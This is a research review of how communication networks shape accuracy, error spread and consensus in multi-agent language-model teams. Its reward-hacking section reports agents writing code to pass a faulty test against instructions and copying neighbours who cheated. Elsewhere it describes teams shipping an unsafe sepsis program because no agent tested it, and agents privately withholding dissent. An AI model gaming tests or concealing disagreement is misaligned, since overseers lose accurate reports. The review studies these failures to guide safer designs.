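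Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate. One knows that a river is just below the level of a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do.

Across 15 models, agents got the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts got it 80.7% of the time. With GPT-4.1 on three tasks, accuracy rose from 10.8% after 5 rounds of discussion to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Groups of three scored 51.4% and groups of seven scored 2.3%, but the two sizes were given different tasks, and only a handful each.

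To find out what was going wrong, Li, Naito and Shirado changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks:

| Accuracy after discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents share one or two key facts and an objection before deciding | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

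The agents didn't share their facts, though they could combine them well once they had them. The table may exaggerate the gains, since Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% with ordinary discussion over all 65 tasks, far above its result on these 18. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact size of the improvement.

Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models, with groups of four choosing between two options in 400 trials per model. A majority of the group chose correctly about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Stronger models can evidently overcome much of the problem, but splitting up the facts made even the best groups less accurate.

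Making agents more trusting would be the wrong way to fix this. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four informants, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to about 62% for Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Agents need to believe a lone dissenter with a decisive fact in a hidden profile and ignore a lone liar in the route task. They can do both only if they check what a peer reports against their other evidence.

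For a designer choosing a network, the hidden profile results mean that adding a link doesn't help if the sender leaves the decisive fact out of its message. But removing a link that would carry that fact may leave the receiving agent with no way to find the right answer.

### Too few links, too few rounds

Even agents that share everything need time to pass it on, because a fact travels only one link per round. If everyone has d neighbours, the facts an agent knows after T rounds can come from at most

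1 + d + d(d − 1) + … + d(d − 1)^(T − 1)

agents, counting itself. In a ring, where d = 2, this comes to 2T + 1. With 16 agents in a ring, each one knows at most 7 of the 16 private facts after three rounds and needs eight rounds to learn them all. In the complete network, one round is enough.

Agents connected in a ring can do well in a debate that stops after two or three rounds, because each agent can answer the question without hearing from those on the far side. The same sparse network can fail when the answer depends on a fact held by a distant agent, because agents that never receive the fact can only guess.

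In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) allowed for this when they asked networks of agents to elect a leader or agree on a value. They gave each network 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the number of links between its two most distant agents, so that a message had time to cross the network and a reply to return. Even with enough rounds, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved almost none of the tasks in networks of 100 agents. In transcripts from smaller networks, some agents settled on a shared strategy too late to carry it out. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may plan better, but they would still need the minimum number of rounds.

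Some delays remain even when every agent can talk to every other agent. Suppose a question asks where the teacher of a company's founder was born, and three agents each hold one of the facts needed. The second agent can't look up the teacher until the first has named the founder, and the third can't look up the birthplace until the second has named the teacher. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, a chain of k such lookups takes a number of steps proportional to k, however many agents share the work.

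For other tasks, a few well-placed links are enough. If 100 agents each hold part of a list and need its largest number, 99 of them can send their own largest number to one collector, which sends back the answer. That takes 198 messages, or 0.02 for each ordered pair of agents. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of 2 to 100 agents tasks of this kind and harder ones, such as sorting a scattered list, and let the agents decide whom to contact. Teams of 100 agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 sent an average of 0.14 messages per ordered pair, seven times as many as the collector method needs to find the largest number. Yet their success rate was only 40.6% on the simplest type of task and zero on the hardest.

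Liu and colleagues examined the logs of about 300 runs. In 37.2% of them, at least one agent submitted an answer before it had heard from enough of the others. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100. In 28.6% of runs, an agent received all the data it needed but still got the calculation wrong. Agents that answer too early need to hear more, but those that miscalculate may already have too much to process. On the hardest tasks, teams that spontaneously chose one agent to collect the data did worse, because the volume overwhelmed it.

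It also matters which agents start with the correct information. In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) spread documents over networks of 100 small models, some of which had incorrect or missing information. More agents ended up with the truth when the most influential ones started with the correct documents. A designer who knows which agents have good information can therefore improve a team by letting more agents read their output, without linking every agent to every other.

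## What happens in larger teams and populations of agents?

A debate usually ends after a few exchanges about one short question, but agents that browse the web or repair software may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with independent, decentralised, centralised and hybrid teams on such tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, team type and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. Teams and single agents had the same overall computing budget.

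| | Tasks completed | Error amplification | Messages per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 0 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.41 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 0.39 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 0.24 |

Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification from the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Independent teams had an error amplification of 17.2, but they failed only 1.18 times as often as single agents (on 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4%). The other three types of team failed about as often as a single agent. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

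### Why independent agents did worst

In these independent teams, a final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so any agent's mistake could end up in the result. Suppose three agents each make a serious mistake on 20% of tasks, independently, and one mistake is enough to spoil the combined report. The report would then be wrong 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. If the same three agents answered a yes-or-no question by majority vote, they would be wrong only about 10% of the time. So the poor result for independent teams is not evidence against having agents work separately and then vote.

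The benefit of communication here seems to come largely from checking. Agents in independent teams left out facts they had already established in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. The decentralised and centralised teams sent messages at nearly the same rate, although only the decentralised agents could all talk to each other. So the gap between these two probably depends more on who checks the work than on how much the agents say.

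More links also introduced new kinds of coordination failure, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. These failures occurred in 12.4% of cases for hybrid teams, which have both a coordinator and links between workers, compared with 3.2% for decentralised teams and 1.8% for centralised ones.

The type of task mattered more than the type of team. On financial analysis, every type of team beat the single agent, by 57% to 81% in relative terms, because agents could study news, filings and operations in parallel. On Minecraft planning, every type did worse, by 39% to 70%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A centralised team split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, and used up its budget on messages about steps that were barely necessary. On command-line tasks, independent teams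 did slightly better than a single agent, while centralised teams did 19% worse.

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Adding agents helped less when a single agent completed more than about 45% of the tasks, so newer models may gain less from teamwork on the same tasks.

### When nobody checks the finished system

Agents can each do their part well and still produce a bad result because nobody tests the combined result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because treating enough patients to meet the first goal put the average cost over the limit.

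The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, all using the same Claude model. A project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the resulting program caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points with Opus 4.1.

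Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave to others a problem they would have dealt with alone. They checked the transcripts for three behaviours: whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, whether any noticed that it was missing sick patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often than agents working alone. Across all five models, the single agent's lead fell from 24 points to 4 after accounting for these behaviours. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed who tested the program rather than assigning the testing at random.

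They then tried several changes to the team and repeated the experiment with a news recommender that was supposed to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. The table shows the average safety improvement over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
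| One coder in charge of safety | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety specification and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The group chat comes closest to a test of denser communication. It connected all nine agents, whereas the ordinary team had only the manager's 8 of the 36 possible links. Its effect on the sepsis task ranged from a gain of 54 points with Mythos Preview to a loss of 3 with Opus 4.6. The gain may not be due to the number of links, because the ordinary team also lacked direct messaging.

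Having agents review each other's code didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable change was to combine the safety specification with a safety lead, who could edit any file. With a lead, someone was responsible for testing the whole program, and the specification seems to have made the coders more cautious.

Diffusion of responsibility was a less convincing explanation for the recommender, where testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the single agent's lead. A flatter structure didn't solve the problem. In another experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals under instructions that put business first. On a seven-point ethics scale, flat teams running on Opus 4.7 scored 0.81 points below a single agent, and hierarchical teams 0.95 below.

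### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other without believing anything false. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and not to write code just to pass the test. Agents that wrote such code anyway were cheating. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded the predictions and methods for each experiment in advance.

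In the largest experiment, each network had 256 agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. The others could see the code their six neighbours submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where the agents followed the rule in all 3,055 cases.

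The gap between 44% and 2% doesn't by itself prove that agents copied their neighbours, because Vaid didn't randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours. Seeing honest code fail could also encourage cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did when they saw no earlier work.

Smaller experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, because they changed only what agents saw. In one, agents saw a record of teammates' submissions in which an automatic check had accepted zero, one or three cheats:

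| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

None of this tests density, because every agent in the 256-agent networks had six neighbours, which fixed density at 6/255, or about 0.02. Vaid also compared clustered networks with random ones and found that 26% of agents cheated in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference of that size.

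The smaller experiments do suggest a way that density could matter. Most of the increase came from the first visible cheat, so the important question may be whether an agent sees any cheating at all. If 2% of agents cheat and each agent reads d others at random, the chance of seeing at least one cheat is

1 − 0.98^d.

If each neighbour independently has a 2% chance of submitting a cheat, an agent's chance of seeing at least one is 4% with two neighbours, 11% with six and 99% with 255. The danger would grow more slowly if agents tend to overlook one cheat among hundreds of honest submissions.

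Agents can also use their links to send warnings, which reduced cheating. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. In the large networks, the cheating rate in the final round was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. Warnings worked much less well once the automatic check had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

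Rejecting cheats wasn't enough to stop them from spreading either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw the code also cheated. They could still learn from the code how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

### Do agents respond to the number or the proportion of peers?

The earlier test with grok-4.3 did not show whether agents respond to the number or the proportion of their peers, and so whether extra links dilute influence. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) measured this with Mistral 7B, a small open model. The researchers showed an agent a political post, told it how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, and asked whether it would do the same.

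When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The proportion was the same, so the number of contacts who had shared the post clearly mattered. But the number needed to persuade an agent rose with its total number of contacts. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six of them had, while an agent with 152 needed roughly 12 to 18. Additional contacts therefore only partly diluted the influence of those who shared the post.

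Baumann and Starnini then simulated networks of 1,000 agents. Three of the four posts needed fewer initial sharers to reach half the population in a random network with an average of five contacts per agent than in one with an average of two. The fourth, which supported gun rights, needed about 3% of agents to share it at the start in the sparser network and 6% in the denser one. One sharing contact out of three persuaded an agent to share this post 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the others. When one contact is usually enough, additional contacts who haven't shared the post may mainly discourage an agent from sharing it.

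So even with the same model, adding links can make one message spread more easily and another less easily. The experiment didn't measure accuracy. The agents had instructions to maximise engagement, and they saw only how many had shared the post, with no arguments for or against it.

### Agreeing on a word among 100,000 agents

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) directly varied the number of links between agents. The agents played the naming game, in which two agents meet, each says one of two words, and they succeed if the words match. Agents remember their last five meetings and gradually settle on a shared convention.

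Querying a language model for every meeting would have been too expensive, so the researchers used tables of probabilities extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. The tables give the chance that each model picks a word after any possible sequence of recent meetings. The researchers used them to simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 agents with 11 pairs of words, including "he" and "she".

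Agents meet one partner at a time, unlike in a debate, so more neighbours means more varied partners but not longer prompts. The experiment therefore separates the number of links from the amount of text each agent reads.

With three of the four models, agreement was fastest when any agent could meet any other and slowest when each agent had four neighbours. In the most extreme case, a QwQ population with four neighbours per agent took 12.2 times as long as a fully mixed one. Having 16 neighbours per agent was enough for most of the gain in speed. No QwQ population with 16 neighbours took more than 1.8 times as long as a fully mixed one, although 16 neighbours among 10,000 agents is a density of only 0.0016.

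Llama's results followed no consistent order. When its agents chose between "young" and "old", populations with four neighbours per agent always reached agreement, while fully mixed populations never did. Agreement disappeared when the researchers kept reshuffling the neighbours, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

### Slow to agree but easy to overturn

Passaro and colleagues also started with populations that had already agreed on one word, then added agents that always used the other. The table shows the share of these committed agents needed to overturn the convention at least half the time when they were placed at random. Each figure is a median over the word pairs. The "preferred" word is the one a fully mixed population tends to choose on its own.

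| Model | Preferred word: four neighbours | Preferred word: fully mixed | Other word: four neighbours | Other word: fully mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, sparse populations were easier to overturn in both directions, even though they had taken longer to agree. QwQ showed this pattern clearly only for the less preferred word. For Llama's preferred word, the sparse population was harder to overturn.

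A convention may be easier to overturn in a sparse network because committed agents sometimes end up close together. If 10% of agents are committed, everyone in a fully mixed population encounters a committed agent in about a tenth of their meetings. If each agent instead meets only four neighbours, about 5% of agents have at least two committed neighbours, so they hear the new word in at least half their meetings. Those agents may switch first and then help convert their other neighbours.

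Position made an even larger difference. In the network with the most unevenly distributed links, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% when they were at the hubs, 16% when they were at random positions, and 35% when they had few links. In a population of 10,000, that is roughly 260, 1,600 and 3,490 agents. Hubs take part in more meetings, so committed agents there repeat their word more often and to more partners.

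However, a convention has no true answer. "He" isn't more accurate than "she", so agreeing quickly on either word doesn't make a population more reliable. Resistance to change isn't always good either, because a population that has agreed on something false should be easy to correct. The committed agents in this experiment offer no evidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether a well-supported correction would spread the same way.

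For questions with a correct answer, much depends on which agents become hubs. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* reports that when 100 agents chose their own links, stronger models often became central, but giving agents different roles could put weaker models at the centre. Networks centred on stronger models spread true evidence, while those centred on weaker models amplified false claims. Strengthening the agents' tendency to link to well-connected agents improved accuracy when that tendency favoured strong models, and weakening it helped when it favoured weak ones.

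### When large groups move towards the truth

Large groups can become more accurate as they agree. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents for eight rounds, using four small models. Some groups answered two-option mathematics questions, and others discussed political statements. Links between agents were either friendly or unfriendly, and each message was labelled with the type of link it came through.

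On the mathematics questions, majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong with all four models. Communication therefore improved on a plain vote for these questions, although it used more computation. One reason may be that the agents had different information to contribute, because each agent's prompt included a worked solution to a different mathematics problem. In most debates, the agents are identical.

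El and colleagues also estimated how strongly neighbours influenced each other. In their model, each neighbour's opinion adds to or subtracts from the log-odds that an agent will choose a particular answer. A friendly neighbour with the right answer had 11% to 17% more weight than one with the wrong answer, depending on the language model. This advantage is small, but it has many chances to affect the result because every agent updates in each of the eight rounds.

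The groups also moved towards agreement on political statements, which have no correct answer. With three of the four models, opinions drifted to the right. Agreement therefore grew both when mathematics answers improved and when political opinions shifted, and a user who saw only the final vote couldn't tell which had happened. The main analysis doesn't compare accuracy in denser and sparser groups, and the unfriendly links make these groups harder to compare with ordinary teams.

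Agents in a population can also agree without influencing each other much if they all run on a model that already favours one answer. De Nobili (2026) separates this shared bias from conformity in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. The study places agents on a grid, where each sees the yes-or-no answers of its four nearest neighbours, and tests what happens when all the answers are reversed. Agents that only conform should behave the same way with "yes" and "no" swapped, so any difference points to a built-in preference. The balance between conformity and bias varied considerably among the three small models tested.

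## Which designs limit errors without losing useful information?

Removing a link blocks good messages as well as bad ones, so an ideal design would keep only the links that help. Several systems try to identify those links. Other designs leave the links unchanged and instead change when agents talk, what they send, or which models they run on.

### Learning which links to keep

*Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) found that randomly deleting 10% to 30% of the links between four GPT-3.5 agents improved their results on MMLU by up to 2.8%. The paper's system, AgentPrune, scores each link to decide which to delete. It runs the team on a few practice questions, sampling links according to their scores, then raises the scores of links that were present when the team answered correctly. A penalty pushes the scores towards simple, repeated patterns to filter out noise. AgentPrune then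 deletes the lowest-scoring links and uses the remaining network for every later question.

*G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) chooses a new communication network for each question. A small neural network takes the question and descriptions of the agents as input, then outputs the probability of a link between each pair of agents. It is trained on 40 or 80 questions. When the task was to write a function that measures the length of a string, it kept only two of five agents, one to design the algorithm and one to write the code.

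Shen and colleagues built EIB-Learner to balance the two effects they had measured, the spread of wrong answers and the spread of right ones. It scores every possible link between agents twice, once by simulating messages along a chain and once by simulating them with every agent connected to every other. A separate small network then weights the two sets of scores according to the question.

These three systems need practice questions with known answers. DySCo, the system in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, instead recalculates the links in every round using a fixed formula. With its default weights, a peer's score is

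0.30 × trust + 0.20 × confidence + 0.25 × disagreement + 0.15 × relevance − 0.10 × cost.

Each agent reads the two peers with the highest scores. Trust has a weight of 0.3 in the score and confidence has a weight of 0.2. Suppose two peers are equally relevant and take the same resources to read. One agrees with the agent and has a trust of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, so its total is 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42. The other disagrees, which adds 0.25, and has a trust of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.6. Its total is 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.25 = 0.52, so it ranks higher. Trust rises when a verifier approves of an agent's reasoning, and also when the agent agrees with the majority.

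| Average accuracy (%) | Vote among independent samples | Random links | Full debate | The system itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPrune, GPT-4 | 85.4 | 84.6 | 87.0 | 89.7 |
| G-Designer, GPT-4 | 85.4 | 84.6 | 87.0 | 89.8 |
| EIB-Learner, GPT-4o | 83.9 | 85.3 | 87.5 | 91.4 |
| DySCo, GPT-3.5 | 77.0 | 78.9 | 80.8 | 82.7 |

The first three rows average the same six benchmarks, and DySCo's row averages three others. All four systems beat every baseline, but the votes didn't use the same number of tokens as the systems. On GSM8K, for example, DySCo used 4,500 tokens per question and the vote among six samples used 2,500. With 4,500 tokens, the vote could have had about eleven samples.

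The systems also differed in more than their links. AgentPrune's agents read messages from both the current round and the previous one, while agents in the random network and the full debate each read messages from only one of these. Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer test by adding AgentPrune to two existing frameworks, AutoGen and GPTSwarm, on three benchmarks. Changes in accuracy ranged from −0.9 to +2.8 points, with an average gain of 0.8, and costs fell by 17% to 76%.

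Sparsity seems to explain little of the accuracy gains. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of G-Designer that favours sparse networks, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on MMLU and 0.6 on GSM8K. When they hid the question from the network designer, it fell by 3.2 and 4.7 points. In EIB-Learner, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 91.1% to 87.5% without the scores from the fully connected simulation, and to 89.3% without those from the chain.

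Learned links have a clearer advantage when one agent is faulty. After an attack on the instructions of one of five agents, G-Designer's accuracy on MMLU fell from 84.5% to 84.2%, while some simpler networks lost up to 11 percentage points. G-Designer can learn during training to cut off a faulty agent, although this presumably works less well if the agent becomes faulty only after training.

### Two random peers

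Shen and colleagues found that AgentPrune and a similar system, AgentDropout, balanced the spread of right and wrong answers no better than moderately dense random networks. Both systems were still about three points more accurate than a random network, so their advantage may come from something other than containing errors.

*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* provides a more controlled comparison. It ran debates among eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, keeping the prompts, the number of peers and the final vote the same throughout. It compared several ways of choosing peers over 14 rounds, then tested whether teams with random peers could stop earlier.

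| How agents got their two peers | When the debate ended | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring | Round 14 | 76.3% | 57,250 |
| One fixed neighbour and one random peer | Round 14 | 77.1% | 57,520 |
| Two new random peers each round | Round 14 | 76.9% | 57,380 |
| A rule based on the team's disagreement | Round 14 | 76.5% | 57,320 |
| Links learned with AgentPrune's method | Round 14 | 76.3% | 57,590 |
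| Two new random peers each round | Round 3 | 77.3% | 12,360 |
| Two new random peers each round | When the majority was stable | 76.1% | 13,820 |
| Two new random peers each round | When the majority was stable and disagreement low | 77.2% | 18,600 |

The accuracies in the table span only 1.2 points, and on some benchmarks, repeated runs of the same method varied by more than that. The complex methods therefore had no visible advantage over choosing peers at random. The study repeated part of the test with three other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. In twelve comparisons, neither the ring nor the disagreement-based rule was reliably more accurate than random peers.

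Each agent's random peers within a round must be distinct, because drawing the same peer twice would waste a message. Choosing new peers each round also spreads information faster. In a ring of eight agents, two exchanges can expose an agent to at most five of the initial answers, including its own, but with new random peers they can expose it to all eight.

This was a hard test for learned links, because all the agents were copies of one model. If every peer is equally reliable, a system has little to learn about whom to trust. The teams in the AgentPrune, G-Designer and EIB-Learner experiments had different roles, so those systems may have had more differences to learn from. The study also tested only an adaptation of AgentPrune, and it didn't compare any of these debates with a plain vote.

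DySCo scored 3.8 points higher on GSM8K than a design that used two random peers. But it also had a verifier, shorter messages and a final vote weighted by trust and confidence. Without the trust weights, its lead fell to one point. So most of the gain seems to have come from judging which agents were reliable. A designer could use those judgments in the vote without changing which agents read each other's messages.

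### When agents share

Delaying communication can protect independent judgment with fewer resources. For example, the four imaging teams of the Event Horizon Telescope worked separately before comparing their pictures of a black hole. A standard debate already includes a short delay because agents first answer alone, but a chain usually doesn't. Alternating between communicating and working separately helped groups of people find better routes, but there is much less evidence that it helps language model agents.

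Stopping a debate early mainly saves money, as the table above shows, but it can also lower accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 91.3% on GSM8K at round 3 and 96.0% after the full debate.

Stopping when agents agree did no better here than stopping at a fixed round. One problem is that agents may go along with their peers without being persuaded, and a rule that stops at consensus would still count them as persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes a test in which an agent completed a factual statement alone, then saw scripted peers unanimously give a wrong answer. Completing the statements took two steps, such as identifying the country where a landmark stands and then recalling a fact about that country. In three of the four models tested, agents that gave in still had their original country represented in their internal activity, alongside the one behind their peers' answer.

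### What agents share

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model when a correct minority can overturn a wrong majority. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees withholds its dissent with probability c. If it does, it adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up, others may reconsider, and γ measures how much more often reconsidering leads to the right answer than to the wrong one. A small correct minority grows only if

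c < γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit is 0.55, so agents must speak up at least 45% of the time. The limit applies when each agent sees three or more peers. There is no limit when each agent sees only one peer, because a single correct statement is then the majority for the agent that sees it. Designers could get some of the same protection by hiding how many peers support each answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* lists anonymous messages and pairing agents among the remedies other researchers have tried.

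Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models with hidden-profile tasks. Telling agents to answer honestly made them withhold less and increased the benefit of discussion, while telling them to value cohesion did the opposite. But openness alone often wasn't enough. When the researchers prevented four models from withholding dissent, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public as in private.

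Agents that reasoned at length before answering were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately, and they tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold the rest. Switching off reasoning increased the benefit of discussion. A less drastic remedy would be to make agents share their evidence before they state a conclusion, which was the most effective change in the hidden-profile experiments by Li, Naito and Shirado.

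### More exploration instead of fewer links

That result supports Rosenstock and colleagues' objection to sparse networks of scientists. A group that risks settling on an answer too early could explore more or demand stronger evidence instead of discarding data.

In He and colleagues' map search, exploring with a random first move raised payoffs far more than the choice of network did. But in Jha and colleagues' bandit experiment, forced exploration did not help connected groups outperform isolated ones.

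For a question with a fixed answer, agents can explore by considering more varied first answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tests this by sampling ten answers and starting the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. If seven of the ten are right and the other three are all different, the chosen five contain all three wrong answers and only two copies of the right one. This keeps minority answers in the debate but discards much of the evidence in the original vote.

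The same study also trained agents to report a confidence from 0 to 10 that matched how often they were right, and to take their peers' confidence into account. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
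| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Varied first answers improved debate by 4.6 points with Qwen and 2.8 with Llama, but debate then beat the plain vote by at most about one point. They also raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer, from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama. The teams therefore had many more right answers available, but seldom picked them out.

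Using different base models is another way to get varied answers, but its benefit is also limited because different models often make the same mistakes.

### A higher standard of evidence

Confidence reports are one attempt to help a team recognise right answers. Part of their gain over the plain vote may come from extra training, since the vote used models without it. A version of the experiment with varied first answers and agents trained to choose correct answers, but no confidence reports, averaged 74.0% with Qwen and 70.0% with Llama. The reports themselves therefore seem to have added about two points with Qwen and one with Llama. The improvement over the vote also carried over to two benchmarks that the training didn't include.

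Without such training, a confident mistake may influence agents more than a hesitant right answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) warns that showing agents each other's ratings risks cascades of overconfidence. DySCo faces a similar risk, because an agent that is confident or lucky early on gains trust and then influences later rounds. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* suggests occasionally adding random links to prevent this.

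Designers can also prompt agents to be harder to persuade. *Free-MAD* (2025) treats an agent's answer as a mixture of independent reasoning and conformity, with the prompt controlling how strongly the agent conforms. But an agent that resists bad arguments may resist good ones too. A higher standard for changing an answer helps most when it depends on something other than the agents' opinions, such as a calculation, a test or a document.

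A designated checker can limit errors without losing useful information if it has access to the work itself. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, putting one coder in charge of safety helped more than a group chat for the whole team. But a checker that runs on the same model as the other agents and only reads their answers may miss the same errors they do.

Rosenstock and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest when agents have different facts or can gather new ones, because cutting links loses information that agents with better habits could have used. Cutting links loses much less in a debate where every agent has the same question and documents, so it is a reasonable way to save tokens there, though a poor substitute for checking the answer.

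### A six-agent team with and without a check

Suppose six agents solve a puzzle whose solution is hard to find but easy to check. Each is right 40% of the time, independently, and the wrong agents all make the same mistake. A majority vote, with ties broken at random, would be right about 32% of the time. A perfect checker only needs one right answer among the six, which it will have

1 − 0.6⁶ = 95%

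of the time. The checker doesn't have to be perfect. If it accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong ones, and the team submits a random accepted answer, the team is still right about 85% of the time.

The agents therefore shouldn't communicate at first. The program should check all six answers and submit one that passes. If they all fail, each agent can read the failed attempts of two random peers, along with the reasons the checker rejected them, and try once more. Those reasons are new evidence, which an ordinary debate doesn't provide.

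Suppose nobody can check the answer, there are two options, and the agents share a bias. All six copies of the model give the same answer, which is wrong 70% of the time, so the team will be right 30% of the time in any network. Neither random peers nor honesty will help, because no agent disagrees. DySCo might make matters worse by giving agents more trust when they agree with each other. In Mansuri and colleagues' model, a bias that makes agents reconsider in the wrong direction makes γ negative, so even a correct minority that always speaks up can't bring the team to the right answer.

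A better use of six agents would be to replace three of them with copies of a second model and keep the two groups apart. Suppose the second model is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent of the first model's. Both groups are then wrong on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of questions, and they disagree on

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54%.

When the groups disagree, the designer can't tell which is right but can send the question to a person for review. This reduces unreviewed wrong answers from 70% to 28%. Letting the groups debate first could remove the disagreements that the designer uses to choose questions for review.

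In practice, different models make some of the same errors, so more than 28% of the answers would probably be wrong without anyone noticing. If the second model has exactly the same bias as the first, the groups will never disagree, and the team will need evidence from outside the models to discover its mistake.
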